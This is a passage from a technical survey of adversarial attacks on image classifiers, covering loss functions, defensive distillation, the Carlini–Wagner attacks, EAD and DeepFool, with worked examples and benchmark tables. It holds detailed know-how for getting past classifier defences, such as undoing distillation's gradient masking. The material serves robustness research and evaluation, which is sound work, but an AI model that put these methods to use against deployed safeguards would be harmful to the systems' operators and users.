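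What happens at the other end of the path may explain those distances. On the three-pixel linear classifier, where the shortest successful change has length 0.20, the clipped margin gives the objective $r^2 + c\,(0.6 - 3r)^+$. The penalty's gradient has constant size $3c$ until the image reaches the boundary, then drops to zero. The image therefore stops at 0.20 for every $c$ of at least about 0.134.

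| Penalty weight $c$ | Distance, clipped margin | Distance, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 (fails) | 0.09 (fails) |
| 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.87 |

The clipped margin works with any large enough weight, whereas cross-entropy requires exactly the right one. Clipping also helps when no weight on cross-entropy works, as in the previous section's three-image example, where none made the closer adversarial image the best of the three. The clipped margin is about 0.54 at the original and zero at both adversarial images, so the closer one has the lowest total for any weight $c$ above 0.074.

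This can't be the full explanation either. On the real network, even $f_6$ was sensitive to the weight $c$. It rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded, but the distance grew as $c$ increased. The function $f_7$, which has no cut-off, did almost as well as $f_6$. With two classes, $f_7$ is identical to cross-entropy apart from a constant. With ten, cross-entropy also wastes distance on the weaker wrong classes, as it did in the previous section's three-class example. It is unclear whether that alone accounts for the gap between 3.53 and 4.35.

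A later experiment favoured cross-entropy. Ozbulak and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images and rescaled every step so that each loss changed the image by the same amount per iteration. The label first switched to the target after an average of 55 steps with cross-entropy and 95 with a version of the margin loss. Cross-entropy also needed the least total $L_2$ change. The attacks used no distance penalty and no search for a weight, and the margin version aimed for a lead of 20 logits over the next class. The experiment therefore tested how well each gradient points towards the target, not how close the final image can stay to the original. Ozbulak and colleagues instead criticise cross-entropy because its gradient fades once the network is confident in the target, so it can't produce examples that the network misclassifies by a very wide margin.

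### Defensive distillation

The strongest practical argument for logits came from distillation, a defence that seemed to work. Distillation was originally a way to copy a large network into a smaller one by training the small network on the large one's output probabilities instead of the correct labels. Nicolas Papernot and co-authors adapted it as a defence, keeping both networks the same size. In their tests, it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

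The defence depends on a modified softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender proceeds in four steps:

1. Train a first network with the softmax at temperature $T$, for example 100.
2. Run it on the training images, still at temperature $T$, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, also at temperature $T$.
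4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network has to learn logits about 100 times larger to produce confident outputs. The last step removes this division when the network is used, which produces the apparent robustness. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one, an 83-fold increase.

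Suppose an ordinary network's top two logits differ by 5, so the second class is about 0.7% as probable as the first. If all the logits are multiplied by 100, the gap becomes 500 and the ratio falls to about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about $10^{-45}$, so the ratio rounds to zero. The gradient does too, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, because multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change any label.

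L-BFGS and DeepFool both stopped working for this reason. In exact arithmetic, the target's cross-entropy would have kept a large gradient, as the formula above shows, but code that computes the probability first and then takes its logarithm loses this gradient to rounding. Replacing cross-entropy with a function of the logits got L-BFGS working again. So did dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which undoes the defence's last step.

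Some attacks failed even when they used logits. JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time according to an estimate of each pixel's influence, fails in its usual logit form because it treats all logits as equally important. It can reject a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 because the same pixel would raise the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class has no chance of being predicted. Distillation magnifies such irrelevant differences. FGSM also failed, even after the logits were divided by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

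Their attacks, which use the target margin, succeeded on every image tried against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. That is fair for MNIST, where the average $L_2$ distance for a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2, but on CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, a large relative increase, even if image changes of either size are hard to see. They then trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success fell sharply as the temperature rose, as the defence's inventors had reported, but the distance the new $L_2$ attack needed had a correlation of only $-0.05$ with temperature. Strongly misclassified images computed on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one, so an attack could avoid using the defended network's gradients altogether.

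### The same choice inside a fixed budget

An untargeted loss-ascent attack raises the cross-entropy of the correct class $y$, whose gradient is

$$-(1-p_y)\nabla Z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla Z_i$$

Every coefficient is close to zero when the network is confident in the correct label, so the gradient is now weak at the original image, where the attack begins. PGD under an $L_\infty$ budget uses only the sign of each derivative, so it still works when the derivatives are around $10^{-30}$, but not when they have rounded to zero.

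Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, first on the network as released and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original network, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits, which doesn't change the predicted labels, was enough alone to restore the gradients and gave a much lower estimate of robustness.

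The margin loss avoids the softmax:

$$\max_{i \ne y} Z_i - Z_y$$

It is the negative of the margin, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Its gradient does not fade with confidence, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide the gradient again. They proposed dividing by another difference of logits. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $Z_{\pi_1}, Z_{\pi_2}, Z_{\pi_3}, \dots$, their difference-of-logits ratio is

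$$-\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i}{Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_3}}$$

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the margin loss is $-2$ and the ratio is $-2/4 = -0.5$. A defender can multiply the logits by 100 without changing the classifier's decisions. The margin loss then becomes $-200$, but the ratio is still $-0.5$. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves both the decisions and the ratio unchanged.

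Because of the division, the attack can also raise the ratio by lowering the third logit, which doesn't bring the image any closer to misclassification. Lowering that logit from 1 to $-1$, for example, raises the ratio from $-0.5$ to $-0.33$. The targeted version needs a different denominator, $Z_{\pi_1} - (Z_{\pi_3}+Z_{\pi_4})/2$. With the old one, if the target was the third-ranked class, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the loss would be stuck at $-1$.

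The table gives the average accuracy remaining after the attack on the 43 networks from the Auto-PGD comparison. The first column is for PGD with momentum and a fixed step size of a quarter of the budget, and the second is for Auto-PGD.

| Function | PGD, fixed step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

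Both logit-based losses, the plain margin and the ratio, are clearly stronger than cross-entropy. On average, the ratio does no better than the margin with a fixed step size and about one point better with Auto-PGD. It helps most on unusual networks. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than the ratio and never more than 5% better. For $L_2$ attacks, Croce and Hein found only small differences among the three losses.

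### A case where maximising cross-entropy misses

Careful code can avoid many vanishing gradients, but it can't help when the exact maximum of cross-entropy isn't an adversarial example, as in the earlier ten-class case. Robey and colleagues also work out this failure for a linear classifier with two inputs, whose three logits are

$$Z_1 = -x_2, \qquad Z_2 = -x_1, \qquad Z_3 = x_1$$

The original point is $(0, -1)$, where the logits are $(1, 0, 0)$ and class 1 is correct. The attacker may make any change $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ of $L_2$ length up to 0.8, which gives logits of $(1-\delta_2,\, -\delta_1,\, \delta_1)$.

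Raising cross-entropy means making the correct class's probability as small as possible, which is the same as maximising

$$\frac{e^{-\delta_1} + e^{\delta_1}}{e^{1-\delta_2}}$$

For a given $\delta_1$, the best $\delta_2$ is as large as the budget allows, $\sqrt{0.64 - \delta_1^2}$. Moving $\delta_1$ away from 0 raises the numerator, but it also makes $\delta_2$ smaller, so $Z_1$ falls by less. The second effect is larger here, so the maximum is at $\delta_1 = 0$ and the attacker chooses $(0, 0.8)$. The logits are then $(0.2, 0, 0)$, so the label hasn't changed.

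An attacker who maximises the margin loss for class 3 alone raises $Z_3 - Z_1 = \delta_1 + \delta_2 - 1$. The best direction is diagonal, and using the full budget gives $\delta = (0.566, 0.566)$.

| Change | Probabilities of classes 1, 2, 3 | Cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0.8)$ | 0.38, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.970 | Still class 1 |
| $(0.566, 0.566)$ | 0.40, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.920 | Class 3, attack succeeds |

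Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. In this example, it is highest when the two wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, although neither is then more probable than the correct class. The nearest adversarial example is at a distance of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, but for every budget between 0.71 and 1, the exact maximiser of cross-entropy is still classified correctly.

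Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for the margin loss that holds for any network. If the largest value of $Z_j - Z_y$ over all wrong classes $j$ and all changes within the budget is positive, the change that attains it is an adversarial example. Otherwise, no change within the budget can raise a wrong class's score above the correct one's. The proof is short because it follows directly from the definition of misclassification. The guarantee applies to the true maximum, which PGD may not find.

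### One run for each wrong class

An attack on the margin loss can move towards a wrong class that is out of reach, even on a linear classifier, as the one-input example from Gowal and colleagues showed. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) gives a three-class example with two inputs. The correct class has a logit of 0.105, the second $-0.442$ and the third $-0.4875$. The second class has a slightly higher logit than the third, but an attacker would have to move 0.72 to reach it and only 0.50 to reach the third. The paper's stated budget of 0.4 is too small for any attack to succeed. With a budget of 0.6, the example works as intended. PGD with the margin loss moves towards the second class and gets stuck at the edge of the budget, while PGD with cross-entropy, which is pulled towards both wrong classes, reaches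 the third after two steps.

MultiTargeted, an attack by Gowal and colleagues, avoids depending on which class is ahead by making a separate PGD run for each wrong class $t$ and maximising $Z_t - Z_y$ in that run. In both two-input examples, the run aimed at class 3 succeeds. On a linear classifier, each difference of logits is linear, so any local maximum over a convex set of allowed changes is also a global maximum. The largest of several such differences is convex, and gradient ascent on a convex function can stop at a local maximum that is not global. Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack on a linear classifier if it has at least one run per wrong class.

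They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an adversarial example existed, MultiTargeted always found one, while ordinary PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. PGD's success rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable.

Deep networks have no such guarantee, so the benefit depends on how close to linear they are within the budget. With 180,000 gradients per image for each attack, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for tuned PGD. A second CIFAR-10 network, trained with TRADES, fell to 53.07% under MultiTargeted and 53.70% under PGD. PGD was stronger on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted, each with 1.8 million gradients. Gowal and colleagues found that this network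 behaves much less linearly around its test images, so extra random starts help more than separate targets.

The choice of surrogate can also change how two defences compare. On ImageNet, a network with added "denoising" layers appeared more robust than the same architecture without them when attacked with ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

Robey and colleagues derived nearly the same algorithm from their proof and called it BETA, for "best targeted attack". It raises one logit difference for each wrong class and keeps the best result. On nine leading CIFAR-10 defences, 30 steps of BETA from a single start left accuracy within 0.17 percentage points of that under the full AutoAttack ensemble and ran about five times as fast. Targeted Auto-PGD with the same 30 steps was at least as strong on all nine, so BETA's standard optimiser gave it no advantage. Both methods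 target the wrong classes one at a time. All nine networks had been trained for robustness, so the result doesn't show that 30 steps would be enough against a defence that hides its gradients.

### Switching functions during a run

Running the attack once for every wrong class takes a lot of compute when there are 1,000 classes. Antoniou and colleagues instead use a single run and change the function partway through, for example from cross-entropy to the margin loss after half the steps. The second half then starts where the first ended, which may be a point that optimizing the second function from the original image would not have reached.

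The test covered 25 published defences, using 100 signed steps of a quarter of the perturbation budget and no random starts. Neither cross-entropy nor the margin loss was the stronger attack on every network. On one CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy left 56.00% accuracy and the margin loss 51.88%, but on another, cross-entropy left 46.28% and the margin loss 47.44%. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss during the attack beat both on all 25 networks. It lowered accuracy below the better of the two by an average of 1.05 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet.

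Switching from cross-entropy to the difference-of-logits ratio worked about equally well, and using all three functions in turn added very little. Pairing the margin loss with the ratio changed no network's accuracy by more than 0.06 points compared with the better of the two alone. Changing functions therefore helps only if the new function moves the image in a different direction, as cross-entropy does despite its faults when used alone.

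## How the Carlini–Wagner attacks work

Carlini and Wagner based three minimum-distance attacks, one each for $L_2$, $L_\infty$ and $L_0$, on the clipped target margin. Of the functions that always succeeded, this one had given the smallest changes. The $L_2$ attack is the basic one, and the other two adapt it to norms that gradient descent handles badly.

### The $L_2$ attack from start to finish

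The attack minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$$

with

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The optimiser adjusts $w$, which holds one unrestricted number per pixel value, and the tanh function turns each number into a valid pixel. With the confidence setting $\kappa$ at zero, $f$ is the clipped target margin. The attacker then does the following:

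1. Choose a target class $t$ and a starting value for the penalty weight $c$.
2. Run the Adam optimiser on $w$ for a fixed number of steps.
3. Raise $c$ if the attack failed or lower it if the attack succeeded, and run Adam again.
4. Repeat from random starting points near the original image, if time allows.
5. Take the closest successful image, round its pixels to values that an image file can store, and repair it if rounding has undone the attack.

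Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found solutions as good as Adam's but took substantially longer. Adam came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps 92% of the time. The tests of the seven functions still allowed 10,000 steps for each value of $c$.

### Three ways to keep pixels valid

The L-BFGS-B optimiser enforces the box constraint itself, but Adam does not. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of adding it.

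Projected gradient descent clips every pixel to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. This can interfere with an optimiser whose updates depend on earlier steps. Suppose a pixel is at 0.95 and an optimiser with momentum moves it up by 0.10, carrying 90% of each update into the next. Clipping stops the pixel at 1. If the gradient alone would now lower the pixel by 0.02 per step, the carried-over update still outweighs it, and the pixel stays at 1 for three more steps.

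Clipped gradient descent lets the variables go outside [0, 1] and puts the clipping inside the objective, as $f(\min(\max(x+\delta, 0), 1))$. The network receives a pixel value of 1 whether the variable is 1.2 or 1.19, so the derivative of $f$ with respect to that variable is zero, even if a pixel value of 0.9 would be better. Carlini and Wagner warn that the search can get stuck in this flat region. In the printed formula, however, only $f$ uses the clipped image. The distance term would still move the variable back towards its original value, so it can stay stuck only if the code also clips the image before measuring the distance.

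The change of variables avoids clipping. Since tanh lies between $-1$ and 1, every value of $w$ gives a valid pixel, so any optimiser can work on $w$ without restriction. The change makes the flat stretches of clipped gradient descent less flat, although Carlini and Wagner describe it as a smoothed form of that method that removes them. The derivative of a pixel with respect to its $w$ is $2x'(1-x')$, which is 0.5 for mid-grey and about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite $w$, and most pixels in an MNIST digit are close to pure black or white. The implementation therefore multiplies by slightly more than $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

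The comparison below uses the clipped target margin on 1,000 MNIST cases. All three methods succeeded in every case. The entries are average distances but, as with the other results of this experiment, they may be squared distances.

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of variables | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Clipping after each step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
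| Clipping inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |

Clipping inside the objective was clearly the worst. Clipping after each step did about as well as the change of variables, and slightly better on harder targets, even though the attack used Adam, the kind of optimiser this clipping was supposed to disrupt. The change of variables is convenient, but these results don't show that the attack depends on it.

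### Searching for the penalty weight

On a deep network, setting $c$ too large produces larger perturbations, even with the clipped margin. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds, so that the optimiser minimises both terms at once.

The smallest successful $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best $c$'s distance 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. Choosing this $c$ is a good rule of thumb, but it can miss the closest example, so an implementation should keep the best image from every round.

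The right weight also differs greatly between images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the attack on MNIST and plotted the best $c$ it found for each image. The values ranged from $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to $2^5$ (32), and adversarially trained networks often needed higher values.

Because of this variation, a binary search like the one in the L-BFGS attack finds a weight for each image separately. The search starts at 0.001 and multiplies the weight by ten after every failure until the first success. After nine rounds in total, it places the three-pixel classifier's threshold of about 0.134 between 0.128 and 0.156.

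On a real network, every round is a complete optimisation. In their technical report on the CleverHans library, Papernot and colleagues suggest fixing $c$ to save time. Rony and colleagues measured the effect of this in untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. The full version had nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps, with early stopping. The short version had one round of up to 100 steps, and they tuned its weight and learning rate for each dataset.

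| Dataset | Mean $L_2$ distance, full search | Gradients per image | Mean $L_2$ distance, fixed $c$ | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 | 54,007 | 1.59 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 0.173 | 91 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 21,309 | 0.986 | 48 |

On the two small datasets, the short version had to move images only 12% to 14% farther than the full version did, and it used a tiny fraction of the computation. On ImageNet, it had to move them twice as far. Shortening the attack weakened targeted attacks more. When the attacker had to reach the hardest wrong class for each MNIST digit, the short version succeeded 31.7% of the time and the full version always succeeded. The short version used both fewer steps and a fixed weight, so these figures don't separate the two effects.

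### The confidence setting

With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ stops decreasing at the decision boundary. With a positive $\kappa$, it keeps decreasing past the boundary until the target's logit exceeds every other class's by $\kappa$. Softmax turns a logit difference of $\kappa$ into a probability ratio of $e^\kappa$, so a lead of 5 logits makes the target about 148 times as probable as the runner-up.

A larger lead requires a larger change. On the three-pixel classifier, the shortest change that gives the target a lead of $\kappa$ has length $(0.6+\kappa)/3$, so raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.6 doubles the length from 0.20 to 0.40. The smallest sufficient $c$ also doubles, to about 0.27.

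Because $\kappa$ is measured in logits, its meaning depends on the scale of the network's logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100, for example, turns a lead of 0.2 into a lead of 20. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 0 when they measured distances and raised it to produce examples that transfer to other networks.

### Restarts and rounding

Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, so the attack can repeat the search from random starting points. It draws these points uniformly from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. Almost all the volume of a 784-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so a typical restart on an MNIST digit begins about as far from the original as that adversarial example.

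The optimiser treats pixels as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attack multiplies each pixel by 255 and rounds to the nearest integer. Rounding rarely matters for an FGSM step of 0.1, which moves each pixel by about 25 levels, but it matters much more for the small changes this attack finds. The average $L_2$ change for a random ImageNet target was 0.96, and an Inception v3 image has 268,203 values. If that change were spread evenly, it would move each value by 0.47 of a level, and rounding would erase it.

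If rounding spoils the attack, a greedy search tries to restore it by changing one pixel value at a time. Carlini and Wagner say this search never failed. Their reported success rates all account for rounding.

### The $L_\infty$ attack

Gradient descent minimises the objective very poorly when $\|\delta\|_\infty$ replaces the squared $L_2$ distance, because this norm penalises only the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. At each step, the misclassification term pushes both changes up by 0.02, and the norm pushes the larger one down by 0.04. The changes go from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.48, 0.51) and then back to (0.50, 0.49), so the two steps make no progress. In an image with hundreds or thousands of pixels, the norm still acts on only one pixel at a time.

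The $L_\infty$ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \big(|\delta_i| - \tau\big)^+$$

With $\tau = 0.45$, the penalty pushes the same two pixels down together, to (0.48, 0.47) and then (0.46, 0.45). The printed formula omits the absolute value around $\delta_i$, presumably by mistake, since darkened pixels would then receive no penalty.

The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1. Whenever the optimiser finds a solution with every change below $\tau$, the attack multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops at the first failure. Reducing $\tau$ from 1 to 0.13, a typical result for the easiest MNIST target, takes about 20 reductions, and reaching 0.004, or one level out of 255, takes more than 50. To find $c$, the attack starts with a very low value and doubles it after each failure, up to a fixed limit.

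### The $L_0$ attack

The number of changed pixels has no useful derivative, because a tiny change to a pixel counts as much as a large one. The $L_0$ attack starts with permission to change every pixel and removes pixels from the permitted set one at a time:

1. Run the $L_2$ attack on the permitted pixels to get a change $\delta$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of $f$ at the altered image.
3. Estimate each pixel's contribution as $g_i \delta_i$, the derivative multiplied by how far the pixel moved.
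4. Freeze the pixel that contributes least at its original value, and return to line 1.
5. Stop when the $L_2$ attack fails, and return the last success.

The saliency-map attack does the opposite, starting from an empty set and adding pixels.

On the three-pixel classifier, the shortest $L_2$ change is about $(-0.133, 0.067, -0.133)$. The first and third pixels each lower the margin by 0.267, and the second lowers it by 0.067, so the attack freezes the second. The next $L_2$ run gives $(-0.15, 0, -0.15)$, and the two remaining pixels contribute equally. If the attack freezes either one, the other must fall by 0.3, which is the exact $L_0$ solution.

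In the paper, the attacker freezes the pixel with the smallest $g_i\delta_i$, where "smallest" must mean smallest in absolute value. A useful pixel lowers $f$, so its product is negative, and the most useful pixel has the most negative product. If the sign counted, the attack would freeze the first or third pixel and then the other, leaving only the second, which can't succeed alone. The attack would then return two pixels instead of one.

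The attack finds a set of pixels from which it can't remove its next candidate, but a smaller set may exist. Choosing which pixel to freeze by the size of its change alone led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels as using the gradient too. To save time, each $L_2$ run begins from the previous solution, which is usually close to the new one. The weight $c$ starts at about $10^{-4}$ and doubles after each failure until the run succeeds or $c$ exceeds a limit such as $10^{10}$.

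### The 2016 comparison

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 had labelled correctly. For each image, they targeted a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest wrong class. On ImageNet, they approximated the easiest and hardest cases by sampling 100 of the 1,000 classes. They say they don't consider untargeted attacks, but their ImageNet results include them.

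Carlini and Wagner wrote their own versions of DeepFool and of the single-step and iterative gradient-sign attacks. The gradient-sign attacks require a preset limit on the size of the perturbation, so they searched for the smallest limit that worked on each image. This made the resulting distances comparable with those of attacks that minimize distance directly.

DeepFool can't aim at a chosen class, so it appears only where any wrong label would do. The average $L_2$ distances were:

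| Setting | Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest target | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.32 | 0.91 |

The paper claims that the best earlier attacks need 2 to 10 times as much distortion as its $L_0$ and $L_2$ attacks, but on MNIST the best earlier $L_2$ attack needs only about 1.6 times as much.

A later test reversed the order on ImageNet. Rony and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 correctly labelled ImageNet images with Inception v3, and measured average distances of 0.380 for DeepFool and 0.469 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool's average excludes the 1.5% of images on which it failed, but its median was also lower when failures counted as very large distances. They used a different implementation of DeepFool and their own port of the Carlini–Wagner attack, so a change in either could explain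 the reversal. On MNIST the original order held, and DeepFool succeeded on only 75.4% of the digits.

Under $L_\infty$, the repeated gradient-sign attack came much closer to matching the Carlini–Wagner attack. The table gives average distances over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

| Setting | Carlini–Wagner $L_\infty$ | Repeated sign steps | Single sign step |
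|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest target | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, random target | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.26 (42%) |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target | 0.0092 | 0.0078 | 0.015 (99%) |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.029 (51%) |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random target | 0.006 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| ImageNet, hardest target | 0.01 | 0.03 (98%) | none (0%) |

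Carlini and Wagner's claim that their attacks found closer examples for every norm on every dataset has exceptions. Repeated sign steps needed a 15% smaller change on CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, and the new attack tied with single and repeated sign steps on untargeted ImageNet. The new attack's advantage is clearest on hard targets. A single sign step rarely reached a chosen class on ImageNet, however large a change it was allowed.

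The paper also says that flipping the lowest bit of each ImageNet pixel is enough to produce any desired label. Flipping that bit changes a value by one level, or about 0.004, which matches the untargeted average. But random targets needed 0.006 on average (about 1.5 levels) and the hardest needed 0.01 (about 2.5 levels), so the claim can't hold for every target.

The $L_0$ attack improved most on earlier work. For random targets, it changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 45 and 58 for the better of two versions of the saliency-map attack. On ImageNet, the saliency-map attack would have had to compare about $2^{36}$ pairs of values at every step, so Carlini and Wagner counted it as failing. Their $L_0$ attack always succeeded there and changed an average of 410 pixels for a random target, less than half a percent of the image.

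### How long the attacks take

Carlini and Wagner report that their $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than repeated sign steps. Their $L_0$ attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised version of the saliency-map attack. They give no exact times because they think an unfair comparison would be worse than none. Of their three attacks, they had written only the $L_2$ attack to process hundreds of images at once on a graphics card, which made it 10 to 100 times faster.

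Independent timings show how much an attack's speed depends on its implementation. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) averaged the time per image over 100 images from each dataset, using the original code for the Carlini–Wagner attacks. Those attacks targeted the next class in the list after the correct one, while the sign-step attacks were untargeted.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
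|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign step | 0.002 s | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Repeated sign steps | 0.01 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ | 0.3 s | 10.4 s | 20.6 s |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_\infty$ | 51.2 s | 225 s | 211 s |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_0$ | 68.8 s | 367 s | 608 s |

The $L_\infty$ attack took about 170 times as long as the $L_2$ attack on MNIST and 10 times as long on ImageNet, although Carlini and Wagner call the two about equally fast. Much of the gap is probably because the $L_2$ code runs in parallel. The $L_\infty$ attack also took about 1,000 to 5,000 times as long as repeated sign steps. It would be too slow for adversarial training, but it is practical for someone who needs only a few adversarial images.

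### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, extended the $L_2$ attack to the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. They keep the same $f$ and minimise

$$c \cdot f(x') + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the Carlini–Wagner objective. Statisticians call the combination of $L_1$ and squared $L_2$ penalties an elastic net. The $L_1$ term favours changing fewer pixels because it pushes small changes towards zero as strongly as large ones, whereas the squared $L_2$ term pushes small changes only weakly.

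After each gradient step, EAD moves every pixel's total change toward zero by $\beta$, stopping at zero, and then clips the image to the valid range. With $\beta = 0.01$, changes of $(0.05, -0.004, 0.012)$ become $(0.04, 0, 0.002)$.

Chen and colleagues argue that the tanh change of variables doesn't work with the $L_1$ term. When they raised $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST, the average $L_1$ distance for random targets fell only from 22.46 to 22.27 with tanh and Adam, but from 22.63 to 13.56 with EAD. This comparison is unfair to tanh. The standard shrinking algorithm subtracts the step size times the $L_1$ weight. EAD subtracts $\beta$ itself, with a step size that starts at 0.01, so it behaves as if the weight were at least $100\beta$. In the tanh version, a $\beta$ of 0.01 adds only about 0.2 to the objective, compared with about 4 from the squared distance, so it might barely change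 even a perfect optimiser's result.

EAD produces sparser changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack, but they are larger in the other norms. For random targets on ImageNet with $\beta = 0.001$, EAD reduced the average $L_1$ distance from 232 to 69 but raised the $L_2$ distance from 0.71 to 1.56 and the largest change to any pixel from 0.03 to 0.24.

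## Methods that fit neither family cleanly

The Carlini–Wagner attack is slow largely because it repeats a long optimisation for each penalty weight it tries. Several other attacks look for small perturbations without searching over penalty weights. They combine the objective function, the handling of perturbation size and the optimiser in ways that neither family originally did.

### DeepFool

For a linear classifier with two classes, a formula gives the shortest $L_2$ change that reaches the boundary. If $m(x)$ is the margin and $w$ its gradient, that change is

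$$\delta = -\frac{m(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

On the three-pixel classifier, this is $-\tfrac{0.6}{9}(2,-1,2)$, with length 0.20, the exact minimum. The DeepFool attack (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2015) applies this formula to a deep network. It approximates the network as linear around the current image, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes.

With more than two classes, the original class $y$ has a separate boundary with every other class $k$. DeepFool linearises them all and estimates the distance to each:

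$$\frac{Z_y - Z_k}{\|\nabla Z_y - \nabla Z_k\|_2}$$

It then steps toward the decision boundary with the smallest estimated distance. This boundary can belong to a class other than the one with the second-highest logit, because the gap to a lower-ranked class may shrink faster as the input changes. PGD with the margin loss always targets the class with the second-highest logit, which is why it got stuck in the earlier example from Antoniou and colleagues.

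A step that lands exactly on a boundary produces a tie, so DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02 at the end. On the three-pixel classifier, this gives a change of length 0.204 and a margin of $-0.012$.

For the one-dimensional margin $m(d) = 0.1 - 2d + 6d^2$, reaching the boundary takes more than one step. At $d=0$ the margin is 0.1 and the slope is $-2$, so the first step goes to $0.1/2 = 0.050$. The margin there is 0.015 and the slope is $-1.4$, so the second step adds $0.015/1.4$ and reaches 0.0607. The true boundary is at 0.0613. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is Newton's method for finding the root of an equation. The steps stay slightly short of the boundary because this margin curves upwards, but increasing 0.0607 by 2% gives 0.0619, which is past the boundary.

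DeepFool also works in other norms. Under $L_\infty$, it divides by the sum of the absolute derivatives and moves every pixel by the same amount:

$$\delta = -\frac{m(x)}{\|w\|_1}\,\text{sign}(w)$$

This is an FGSM step on the margin, with a step size computed from a formula. For the three-pixel classifier, the formula gives $0.6/5 = 0.12$, which is again the exact answer.

DeepFool computes one gradient per class at every iteration, which takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 classes. It also ignores the box constraint, as Matyasko and Chau (2021) point out in *PDPGD*, so an attacker has to clip the result and check that it still fools the model.

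### Why DeepFool can miss the nearest point

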